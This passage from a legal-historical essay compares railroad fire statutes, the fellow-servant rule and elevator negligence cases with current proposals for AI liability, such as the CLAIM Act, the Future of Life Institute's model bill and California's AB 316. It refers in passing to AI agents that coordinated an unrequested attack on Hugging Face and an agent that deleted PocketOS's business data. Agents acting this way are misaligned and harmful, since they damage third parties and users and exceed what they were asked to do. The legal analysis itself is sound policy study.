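| Missouri, 1887 | A locomotive on its line caused the fire, directly or indirectly | Blame another source, or perhaps the owner's own fault |
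| Prussia, 1838 | The damage arose from transport on the railway | Prove the victim's fault or an unavoidable external accident |

The defence based on the owner's fault was narrow in Massachusetts. In *Ingersoll v. Stockbridge & Pittsfield Railroad* (1864), Justice Hoar held that an owner did not lose protection by building close to the line, or even partly on the railroad's land with its consent. All these rules still required the victim to show where the fire came from, since a barn that burned after a train passed might have caught fire from a lantern.

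### Precautions and insurance

These cases are better evidence of who paid than of whether fires became rarer. In theory, strict liability should have encouraged railroads to take precautions even when a farmer could never have proved in court that skipping them was negligent, such as replacing a worn screen early or working an engine less hard on a dry, windy day. Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), used railway sparks to argue that either party might avoid a loss more cheaply. A farmer might prevent a fire by leaving a strip beside the track unplanted, but he has less reason to do so if the railroad will pay for whatever burns.

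There is firmer evidence that railroads used the insurance provision. The railroad in *Eastern Railroad v. Relief Fire Insurance* (1868) had insured property along its route. But in 1873 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court read another railroad's policy as covering only the railroad's own property, not its neighbours', because nothing in the policy suggested otherwise.

Insuring against railroad fires was fairly practical because a railroad could send someone along the line to count the barns, and an insurer could estimate their value. An AI developer has no comparable way to list the property its agents might damage.

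### Did the courts favour railroads?

*Ryan* fits the view of some historians that nineteenth-century judges protected industry. Morton Horwitz, in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), argued that judges replaced older strict rules with negligence partly as a hidden subsidy for economic development. Raising taxes to give railroads money would have been more visible than making accident victims bear their own losses. Lawrence Friedman similarly thought that courts limited liability to leave new enterprises with enough capital to grow.

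Gary Schwartz challenged this account in 1981 after reading nineteenth-century decisions from California and New Hampshire. He doubted that the older law had been as strict as Horwitz supposed. He found that judges often demanded a great deal of care from railroads and sympathised with injured passengers and strangers. They treated railroad employees much worse.

Gifford, who thinks technology mattered more than class, accepts that strict liability came first. In his account, locomotives caused more severe injuries than horses and carts had, so industry faced more in total damages, and judges thought the new machines too useful to burden with them. But his explanation overlaps with the one he rejects, since a judge who limits a railroad's liability because railroads are useful gives it something very like a subsidy, regardless of the judge's views on class.

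Railroad fires fit neither account neatly. In *Ryan*, New York's judges protected a careless railroad, which looks more like favouritism than a neutral preference for negligence. But Massachusetts imposed strict liability within a decade of its first steam railroads, when a subsidy would have been most useful to them. This benefited property owners, who may have had more influence over legislators than injured workers did. Gifford's model deals with personal injuries, so it doesn't directly explain why the law protected property from fire better than it protected people from injury.

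### Three proposals for AI

Several current proposals would apply the same principle to AI, although they differ over who should pay and for what. Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the closest to the fire statutes. She released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, and neither Stanciuc nor Wu mentions a minimum amount of harm. If the draft has none, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without identifying a defective alarm or sandbox. It is less clear that PocketOS would benefit, because the emphasis is on suits by third parties and PocketOS had chosen to use the agent that deleted its data.

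The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is much narrower. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. It would apply only to developers that train or control general-purpose models capable of catastrophic harm, and only if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

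- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The 12-month period matters because agents may cause many small losses. A model that caused 100,000 losses of $10,000 within a year would reach the $1 billion threshold. If the total fell short, someone who lost $10,000 would still have to rely on negligence or product liability. The barn fires that led to the railroad fire statutes would almost never have reached the threshold.

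If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even those involving modified versions. The bill exempts deployers, end users and universities. It also voids contracts that make them cover a developer's liability and rules out the defence that the AI acted on its own.

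Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for what agents do, wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. The law already puts blasting with explosives in this category, and anyone who does such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with AI failures that current science can't predict or prevent.

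### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence against these proposals in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects that general strict liability would make developers pay for other people's wrongdoing. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A perfectly general rule would make the developer liable for the theft, though it only offered good lessons. Or suppose a university carelessly retrains a medical model, which then misdiagnoses patients. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

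This objection has little bearing on the railroad cases. Locomotives could set fire to fields without being misused, and nobody at OpenAI or elsewhere told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The objection has more force against the Future of Life Institute's bill, which explicitly covers models that help people develop biological weapons. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by imposing strict liability only when an agent does something its user did not ask for. Courts would then have to decide what a vague instruction had authorised, but that seems easier than holding a programming teacher responsible for what every student does.

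Ramakrishnan also objects to limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities, because he sees no clear place to draw the line. A model's abilities may fall anywhere between finding a flaw in simple code, which is fairly harmless, and running a long attack on a power grid. The institute's bill partly avoids this problem by measuring the harm afterward, in deaths and dollars, though a court would still have to decide whether the model caused it.

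A more fundamental objection is that strict liability can lead developers to withdraw useful features when they cannot charge for all the benefits. Suppose a medical feature earns its developer 10, is worth another 15 to other people, and causes 12 in harm even with every reasonable precaution. Society gains 13, but a strictly liable developer loses 2 and withdraws the feature. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing and keep the feature if the court agreed that releasing it was reasonable. Ramakrishnan expects similar pressure on thousands of smaller choices, such as whether a chatbot should explain the safe dose of a common medicine or refuse to answer.

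Weil proposes keeping strict liability and having the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice. In the example, a company that received 15 whether or not it kept the feature would take the money and still withdraw the feature. A subsidy tied to the feature would work, but officials would have to decide which of a model's many uses deserved one.

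Railroads also produced benefits they could not fully charge for, such as higher land values beside the line. Shaw acknowledged their public value and still enforced strict liability. Lord Bramwell, an English judge, was blunter in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about sparks from a steam engine on a public road. He thought that if a machine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, it harmed the public and should be suppressed. His view is too simple where much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, but it is a reasonable answer to a company that keeps most of the benefit.

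How strong the objection is also depends on how developers respond to liability. A developer liable for medical advice can cut its risk by making the model refuse questions, which hurts patients. If the harm is an unrequested break-in, the developer can train the agent not to commit them, and users lose little. Ramakrishnan himself would make it easier to sue in such cases. He would let the victim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or plainly breaks legitimate expectations of safety.

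### The decision to run the machine

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about activity levels. Weil thinks negligence law covers only how carefully a company carries on an activity, so it does not cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

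He is right that courts can treat a release as negligent, but the evidence from developers' defences gives his argument little support. A company that took reasonable precautions has a good defence to a negligence claim without arguing that the harm was unpredictable, so the victim of an unforeseen failure may still lose. Courts can also review a decision to release a model more easily than decisions about how much to use it. A jury might find that a railroad should never have run a particular engine, but it would probably not find that the eighth train of the day was one too many. Strict liability makes the company itself consider whether to run that eighth train.

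### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability works less well if the developer cannot pay for the harm it causes, as Shavell showed with smaller sums. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion in harm, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows what each option would cost the developer, which cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

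| Safety programme | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment ($ million) | Total for developer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would be far better for society because it reduces the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million for an extra $190 million. Negligence could do better. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme's total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but his numbers don't support this. A developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million,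 so it would not spend $200 million to escape liability unless its managers were unusually afraid of bankruptcy.

As a partial remedy, Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe, so that developers pay for part of that risk while they still can. This would work only if smaller accidents happened first. The risk that developers can't pay is most serious for the institute's bill, which applies only to catastrophes. A large developer could pay for $1 billion in property damage, but perhaps not for a pandemic.

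### Which company is the railroad?

The comparison with railroad fires works best when one company trains an agent, runs it and profits from it, and the agent harms a stranger. OpenAI was in that position at Hugging Face. Like a railroad, it could choose the machine, how much to run it and what precautions to take. The main difference is that the cause is harder to prove with an agent. A farmer might have seen the train go by, while the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model was involved. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of its use, but that tracing an attack to a published model is often difficult.

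The comparison with railroads is weaker for a business that rents its AI model. A railroad usually owned its engines, so it could repair a faulty spark arrester as well as clear the grass along its tracks. A deployer cannot retrain a rented model, so strict liability for deployers would fall on companies that can take only some of the precautions.

In *Ingersoll*, Massachusetts dealt with one version of this problem. The Stockbridge and Pittsfield Railroad had leased its line to the Housatonic Railroad, which owned and ran the engine that started the fire. Hoar nevertheless held the Stockbridge and Pittsfield liable, because it owned the line and had consented to the engine's use. This gave the victim an obvious company to sue. Hoar added that the Stockbridge and Pittsfield could protect itself by making the Housatonic cover such losses, and that its lease already did so.

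A deployer could make the same arrangement with a developer, but a corner shop can't negotiate with a large AI company as one railroad could with another. The Future of Life Institute complains that contracts now shift liability the other way, from developers to smaller firms. Its bill and Trahan's avoid the problem by making the developer liable from the start.

Whether this resembles the fire statutes depends on how the developer supplies the model. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer is still operating the machine and can monitor it or shut it down. If the developer has published the weights, it is more like a company that built and sold a locomotive. The fire statutes made the railroad strictly liable, not the builder, and the railroad also controlled the land beside the track. Making only developers strictly liable would have the opposite weakness, because a deployer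 that recklessly gave an agent access to its systems would pay only if the victim could prove negligence.

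## Injured railroad workers and the fellow-servant rule

In 1842, Chief Justice Shaw ruled that a Massachusetts railroad owed nothing to Nicholas Farwell, an engineer whose hand its train had crushed. Five years later, Shaw made another railroad, the Western, pay for burning Luke Hart's house. Unlike Farwell, Hart did not work for the railroad that harmed him. Under the fellow-servant rule, an employer was not liable to a worker for a coworker's negligence, but an outsider hurt by the same mistake could still sue the employer under respondeat superior.

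### An overloaded van and a misplaced switch

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), an English case in which a butcher's servant was riding on his master's van when it broke down under too heavy a load. He fell and broke his thigh. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the verdict. Lord Abinger feared that the principle behind the verdict would lead to "an alarming extent" of liability. A master might have to compensate a footman for a drunken coachman's driving, or another servant for a chambermaid putting him in a damp bed. Abinger added that the servant probably knew better than his master whether the van was overloaded, and could have refused to go.

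*Priestley* is an odd foundation for the fellow-servant rule, because the servant's evidence was that the butcher himself knew about the load. Stein argues in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort* (2003) that the case was a failed attempt to make masters owe their servants a duty of care, and he traces the rule to *Hutchinson v. York* instead. Shaw nevertheless cited *Priestley* when he decided Farwell's claim.

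*Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842) arose from an accident on 30 October 1837, when Farwell's passenger train ran off the track in Newton at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had left in the wrong position. The railroad denied that Whitcomb had been careless, but both sides agreed to assume he had been so that the court could decide the legal question.

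Shaw relied partly on Farwell's wages of $2 a day as an engineer, which were higher than his earlier pay as a machinist. He presumed that this pay covered the ordinary dangers of the job, including other employees' mistakes. Farwell was also an employee rather than a stranger, so his rights depended on his contract with the railroad, which did not provide compensation for a colleague's carelessness.

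Shaw's other main argument was about safety. He explained that innkeepers and carriers had to pay for lost goods without proof of fault because they could best guard against the loss and the owner would struggle to prove what had happened. On a railroad, he thought the workers could best prevent accidents, since each one "is an observer of the conduct of the others" and could report a careless colleague, or leave if the company did nothing. This reasoning is close to the modern idea of the least-cost avoider, but it depends on workers being able to see what their colleagues are doing.

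### Workers who could not watch each other

Farwell could not see what Whitcomb was doing. An engineer approaching a switch at speed has little chance to inspect it, and the switchman may be miles away for most of the day. Farwell also knew that Whitcomb had a good reputation. Even a watchful engineer would have had nothing to report before the accident.

Farwell's lawyer argued that the rule should apply only to people in the same department. Shaw replied that nobody could draw the line between departments, since blacksmiths at neighbouring fires may work independently while men hundreds of feet apart in a ropewalk may be making the same rope. He added that the railroad's exemption did not depend only on workers' ability to protect themselves. As a result, the rule also applied in large organisations, where his safety argument was weakest.

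Some courts made exceptions. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *Little Miami Railroad v. Stevens* (1851), an engineer was hurt in a collision on the day the railroad moved its trains' passing point about three miles. The court let him recover because the conductor at fault was his superior, whom he could hardly supervise.

The argument about wages had a different weakness. If every railroad paid engineers extra for danger, Farwell received something for the average risk. But the Boston and Worcester would gain from hiring better switchmen only if its own engineers then accepted lower pay. To do that, they had to know how its safety record compared with other railroads'. Employers paid lower wages after workers' compensation raised accident benefits, which is some evidence that wages reflected risk, but it doesn't show that each company's wages reflected its own precautions.

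### Contributory negligence and assumption of risk

Two other defences blocked many of the remaining claims. Under contributory negligence, a worker whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident received nothing, even if the company was mostly to blame. Under assumption of risk, a worker received nothing if they had known about the danger and accepted it by staying in the job.

Suppose a moving railroad car crushed a brakeman while he was coupling it to another. If a colleague had signalled too early, the railroad could use the fellow-servant rule. If the brakeman had hurried and slipped, it could argue contributory negligence. If he had noticed that the coupler was worn but used it anyway, he had assumed the risk. Shaw wanted workers to watch for dangers, but a worker who noticed one and stayed on the job could lose his claim as a result.

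These defences gave railroads less reason to buy safer equipment. If they defeated three-quarters of claims, a railroad's incentive was as weak as if it split the loss equally with three other companies, and it might keep a coupler that was well worth replacing.

Railroad work was dangerous. Gifford cites a death rate of 314 per 100,000 railroad workers in 1890, or about one in 320, and rates three or four times as high in certain jobs. By the 1890s, railroad accidents were killing about 6,000 people a year and injuring another 40,000, including passengers and people on the tracks.

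### How legislatures removed the defences

Congress first regulated equipment. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railroads in interstate commerce to fit power brakes and automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to stand between cars to join them. It also provided that a worker hurt by equipment that did not comply with the Act had not assumed the risk merely by staying in the job. Liability alone might not have led railroads to adopt automatic couplers, because they constantly exchanged cars and an automatic coupler was of little use if the next car had an incompatible one.

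For interstate railroad workers, the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 abolished the fellow-servant rule and replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which reduces an award in proportion to the victim's fault. Congress eliminated the defence of assumption of risk under the Act only later. Workers still had to prove that the railroad or one of its employees had been negligent.

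Workers' compensation went further by removing the question of fault. Gifford reports that 43 states adopted it between 1911 and 1921, with support from workers, employers and insurers. In *The political economy of workers' compensation in the early twentieth century*, Fishback describes it as a form of strict liability in which employers replaced up to two-thirds of lost earnings after serious accidents. In return, workers gave up jury trials and payment for pain and suffering.

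Employers accepted workers' compensation partly because they expected to lose the fellow-servant rule anyway, and Gifford thinks they preferred predictable costs to occasional huge verdicts. The old system was also wasteful, with legal fees, court costs and insurance administration consuming 40 to 60 percent of what employers spent on accident compensation. Under the new system, at most 5 percent of what workers received went to lawyers. Employers' total costs still rose, because many more workers filed claims.

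### Did employer liability save lives?

If liability encourages precautions, deaths should have fallen when employers had to pay for more accidents. James Chelius tested this in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) by comparing states' death rates from machinery accidents under negligence law and under workers' compensation. He found that deaths fell after states switched to workers' compensation.

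Price Fishback found the opposite in coal mines. His *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) compared fatal accident rates across coal-mining states in the early twentieth century, which adopted new liability laws at different times. Death rates were higher where the law made employers pay for more accidents. Fatality rates in British coal mines between 1873 and 1914 show little sign of responding to the liability reforms of 1880 and 1897, so they provide little support for either result.

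Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied a much later period, using records of workplace deaths from the 1980s and differences in benefits between states to estimate what would happen without workers' compensation. Their estimates suggest that death rates would be roughly a fifth to a third higher. This is an extrapolation, since no state had recently abolished its system. But deaths are a better measure than injury claims, because workers may report more minor injuries when benefits are generous, which can make a workplace look more dangerous than it is.

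The most convincing explanation for the different results is that prevention cost much less in some workplaces than in others. Suppose a precaution removes a 10 percent chance of an accident for which the employer would owe $600, saving the employer $60 on average. A factory would buy a machine guard for $40, but a mine would not pay $150 for extra supervision to prevent a roof fall. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms, often without a foreman nearby, so supervising them closely could cost more than paying compensation.

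That explains why deaths might not fall. To explain why they would rise, Fishback argues that miners also responded to compensation. Many were paid by the ton, so they lost money when they stopped to prop up the roof. A miner who knew that his family would receive compensation had slightly less reason to stop. Factory workers had less control over the dangers of a machine, so their employer's response mattered more.

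Insurance pricing may also matter. Large employers often paid premiums based on their own accident records, while small ones paid something closer to an industry average and saved little by reducing accidents. The early comparisons also have trouble separating the effect of liability from that of inspection, because states were regulating mines and factories directly in the same decades. Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, investigated whether large employers had weakened those laws and their enforcement, and found that the answer varied by industry.

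The libertarian Cato Institute's *Abolishing OSHA* goes further than this evidence allows. It argues that workers' compensation and tort law provide most protection at work, and that the government should close the federal safety agency. Moore and Viscusi's estimates support the idea that compensation matters, but the evidence from coal mines suggests that it cannot always replace supervision.

For AI agents, this suggests that liability will lead deployers to take cheap precautions first. A deployer can remove an agent's power to delete files at almost no cost, but paying someone to check each of its actions may cost more than the expected damages. Unlike a miner, an agent will not become careless because its victim has insurance, but a business that uses an agent on its own systems might neglect its backups if it expects someone else to pay for lost data.

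### Blaming the agent

A company that tells a victim "the agent did it" makes much the same argument as the Boston and Worcester did. It blames something inside its own operation and leaves the victim with the loss. Unlike Farwell, who could at least try to sue Whitcomb, the victim cannot sue the AI agent.

Shaw's reasoning gives such a company little help. He limited the fellow-servant rule to people who had agreed to work in the business, and Hugging Face had agreed to nothing. PocketOS is a harder case because it chose to use the agent that deleted its data, and because its rights depended partly on contracts. But Shaw left open whether a railroad would be liable to its engineer for a badly built engine. An AI agent is a machine the company supplied, so it resembles the engine at least as much as it resembles Whitcomb.

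The argument that workers can observe one another also fits agents poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could exchange messages, but they did so to coordinate the attack. A developer could train agents to report one another, but the need for such training is a reason to make the developer liable.

A company might also blame another company's AI agent. Shaw considered a similar case, in which one company owned the track and employed the switchman, while another owned the trains and employed the engineer. He was inclined to think an engineer injured by the switchman's mistake could sue the track company, because the engineer and that company were strangers. By the same logic, a company should be liable when its AI agent's mistake harms another company's workers or customers.

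It is hard to tell whose agent made the mistake. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy protected material. The user gave only a general instruction and may have had no practical way to supervise the extra agents. The developer can reply that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Both can cite the agent's autonomy to argue that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying, without having to claim that the agent is a legal person.

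### California's AB 316

California has banned the simplest form of this argument. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 on the bill that created the section, AB 316.

The ban was mostly a precaution. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), there were no examples of a defendant winning with this defence. The committee's example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this and ordered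 the airline to pay him $812.02.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a September 2025 amendment to clarify the point. The enacted Civil Code provision still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity.

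Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. The deployer cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that:

- it tested and restricted the agent with reasonable care
- nobody could have foreseen the deletion
- something else destroyed the records
- the customer, the developer or another company was at fault

The argument about foresight closely resembles the defence California has banned. A deployer may say that the agent's autonomy made its behaviour unpredictable, and a judge will have to decide whether this is evidence about foreseeability or the banned defence in different words. The deployer will probably be able to present most such evidence, because the law expressly protects it.

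AB 316 therefore changes less than the Act of 1908 did, because the defence that Congress abolished had defeated many claims, while the one abolished by California had apparently never succeeded. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove. By itself, AB 316 probably gives companies only a small extra incentive to improve their agents.

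### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

Jurors may blame the AI even if no defendant does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake-kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent that deleted business data.

Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how particular legal rules would turn their percentages into money. They could then revise the percentages while a calculator showed the result.

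Excluding answers that failed an attention check, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, which the researchers had written so that the deployer helped cause the harm. In the manuscript case, three participants first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. Each then reassigned the AI's share differently. The last two columns apply their answers to a $100,000 loss in a state that reduces awards in proportion to the victim's fault.

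| How the participant reassigned the AI's share | Victim / deployer / user | Victim's award | Deployer's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| In proportion to existing fault | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| More to the victim and user, less to the deployer | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects the amount in the last column. What the deployer owes then varies by $25,000, although all three participants started with the same view of the accident.

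Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of fault to victims and users "blame leakage", and measured it in two ways. Assuming the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, fault leaked in 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Assuming everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 27 percent of the 95 answers where the calculation was possible. The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to favour deployers, because many courts already use proportional division when one defendant cannot pay. The higher figure still matters to victims, who may lose money either way. No group in the study answered the same question twice, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

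The experiment also tested rules that change the result abruptly at a fault threshold. Contributory negligence, for example, would reduce all three awards in the table to zero. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent after learning about a rule that denies payment at 50 percent. That change would raise the award on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000.

Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about gradual rules. Nine of those 10 changes helped the victim. Across all the thresholds, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The researchers measured findings of fault and did not report average awards, but the results suggest that jurors would seldom adjust the percentages to spare a victim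 from a harsh threshold.

This is fairly weak evidence about real juries. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and did not deliberate together, and many of their answers were too far from a threshold for a small adjustment to matter. The study also treated the developer and deployer as one party, so it cannot show how jurors would divide fault between them. Nguyen and colleagues note that from January 2027, Colorado courts will divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when covered automated decisions lead to discrimination claims under state law.

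The researchers propose joint and several liability for businesses and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them, just as the Future of Life Institute's bill would let victims do with developers. In the third row of the table, the deployer would owe $75,000 instead of $30,000 if the user could not pay, so it would have more reason to prevent careless use. But the victim still would not recover the money lost by taking on part of the AI's blame, and a deployer with 1 percent of the fault would owe almost the entire loss whenever the user was insolvent.

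## Elevator accidents and the inference of negligence

Jurors can divide fault only after a victim has shown that somebody was careless, and elevator passengers often had no way to show it. A passenger whose car fell might know nothing about the cause, because the machinery that held the car up was out of sight in a shaft or basement. The building's owner ran the machinery, another firm often maintained it, and a third might have made it.

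Some judges responded by requiring owners to take extraordinary care. Some let juries infer carelessness from the accident itself, so the passenger did not have to explain how it happened. California's court did both.

### As careful as a railroad

On 23 December 1878, a customer named Treadwell stepped into a hydraulic elevator on the third floor of a San Francisco store. It fell to the basement and broke his leg. A jury found for him, and the store's owners appealed.

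In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), Justice Thornton of the California Supreme Court compared the elevator's owners to common carriers, businesses such as railroads and stagecoach lines that offer to transport the public. Courts required carriers to protect passengers with "the utmost care and diligence of very cautious persons". Thornton thought elevator owners should meet the same standard, because their passengers could do nothing to save themselves if the machinery broke.

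The owners wanted the jury to excuse a flaw in a piston rod if an ordinary careful examination would have missed it. The trial judge instead asked whether the best known practicable tests would have found it, and Thornton approved. He cited a New York case about a broken axle on a railroad car. The axle looked sound, but bending the iron before fitting the wheels would have exposed the flaw. The railroad had bought the car without asking whether the builder had done this test, and the builder's good reputation was no defence.

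Applied to AI, this standard would require a deployer to find out whether the developer had run the best available tests for dangerous behaviour. But the standard covered only precautions already in practical use, and carriers did not have to try speculative experiments. Even a developer held to this standard would not be liable for failing to do research that might have led to a safer training method.

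Thornton was also inclined to think that Treadwell did not have to identify what the owners had done wrong. Once Treadwell had shown that machinery under their control had broken and hurt him, the owners would have to show that they had not been negligent.

### Three courts in 1901

Illinois accepted the comparison with carriers. *Warren Springer v. Samuel Ford* (February 1901) established that an owner who ran an elevator for tenants owed them the highest degree of care, and that an unexplained breakage raised a presumption of negligence.

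In June 1901, Chief Justice Holmes of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Seaver v. Bradley* that the owner of an office elevator was not a "common carrier of passengers" under a state statute, because the owner could have turned the plaintiff away without owing him anything. Holmes was deciding only what the statute's words meant, but in 1929 a Massachusetts court required no more than reasonable care from the owners of an office elevator.

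The New York case arose from an accident on 6 December 1898. Walter Griffen, the secretary of an insurance company, was riding an elevator down from a meeting on the eighth floor of an office building. The car descended too fast, passed the basement and hit the bumpers at the bottom of the shaft. Iron counterweights of 40 to 60 pounds each then fell through the car's roof, and one killed him.

In *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), a jury had found against William Manice, a building owner, but Judge Cullen of the New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to require the utmost care. Cullen held that Manice owed reasonable care because he had invited people with business in the building to use the elevator. He saw no workable way to apply a stricter rule to elevators but not to boilers, electrical wiring and future dangerous equipment. Reasonable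 care would still require more precautions for a more dangerous machine, just as a prudent person locks up jewellery but not furniture.

Cullen nevertheless let the jury infer negligence from the accident, under a rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Manice argued that the rule applied only to carriers, to businesses looking after someone's goods and to accidents on public roads. Cullen replied that it depended on how the accident had happened, not on the parties' relationship. Five of the seven judges accepted the inference, and a different five rejected the railroad standard.

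States still disagree about how much care an elevator owner owes. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals' *Johns Hopkins Hospital v. Correia* (2007) counts 14 states and the District of Columbia that require reasonable care, and 21 states besides Maryland that require the highest degree. California also requires the highest degree, by statute. The difference probably matters less than it seems. Johns Hopkins had received 32 complaints in six months about the elevator that hurt Jane Correia, and ignoring that many warnings would look careless under either standard.

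### When an accident implies carelessness

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Bond v. Otis Elevator Company* (1965) gives two conditions for res ipsa loquitur:

- The accident and its circumstances reasonably suggest that it would not have happened without negligence.
- The defendant managed and controlled the thing that caused it.

Doris Bond stepped into an automatic elevator on the ninth floor of a Dallas office tower. It dropped several floors and stopped so suddenly that she fell and hurt her ankle. The court thought this met the first condition, since elevators do not ordinarily go into free fall if they are properly maintained. The building's owner and Otis, which had made and maintained the elevator, jointly controlled the machinery. They were also in a far better position than Bond to explain the fall, but neither did.

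The severity of an accident does not by itself justify the inference. Cullen compared two earlier New York cases. The court allowed the inference when a building fell into the street and injured a passer-by, because buildings rarely fall without negligence unless a storm or some other outside force causes it. The court refused the inference when a flywheel burst and a piece of it killed someone in a saloon across the street, because flywheels often burst for reasons that science could not discover or engineers could not prevent.

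The defendant may also answer the inference with evidence. Manice offered none at the first trial, but he did at the second. A reputable dealer had installed the elevator with an automatic stop and a device that cut the power if the cable went slack. The dealer, two insurance companies and the city all inspected it, and one of them had found it in good order a few hours before the accident. Both safety devices had worked, yet the power had kept running after the car reached the bottom, and no witness could explain why. An expert for Griffen had never heard of such an accident and could not suggest a precaution that would have prevented it.

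The second jury also found against Manice, but the trial judge set its verdict aside. In *Griffen v. Manice* (1902), the New York Appellate Division upheld that decision by three votes to two, leaving Griffen's estate with nothing. The majority reasoned that a person of ordinary prudence could not have foreseen the accident.

### Owners, maintenance firms and makers

Many owners hired a firm to maintain their elevators and then argued that the firm was responsible for any accident. Courts often answered that the owner's duty was non-delegable, meaning an owner can hire someone else to do the work but is still liable if they do it carelessly. Thornton gave a practical reason for this in *Treadwell*. A passenger has no say in who builds the elevator, while the owner can choose the builder and negotiate protection in the contract. At the time, the passenger could not sue the builder.

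In Bond's case, the jury found that the owner had been careful and that Otis had failed to maintain the elevator properly. The Supreme Court of Texas held the owner liable for Otis's negligence anyway, but said it could recover the full amount from Otis. The jury had set Bond's damages at $31,254, and the court sent the case back to a lower court to review the evidence and the size of the award.

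Otis relied on a clause in its maintenance contract that left "possession or management" of the elevators with the owner. The court was not persuaded, because the same contract let Otis decide what needed repair. Manice had also relied on a contract, his lease with Griffen's employer, which exempted Manice from liability for elevator accidents. Griffen had signed the lease as a witness, but Cullen held that it did not affect Griffen's personal rights.

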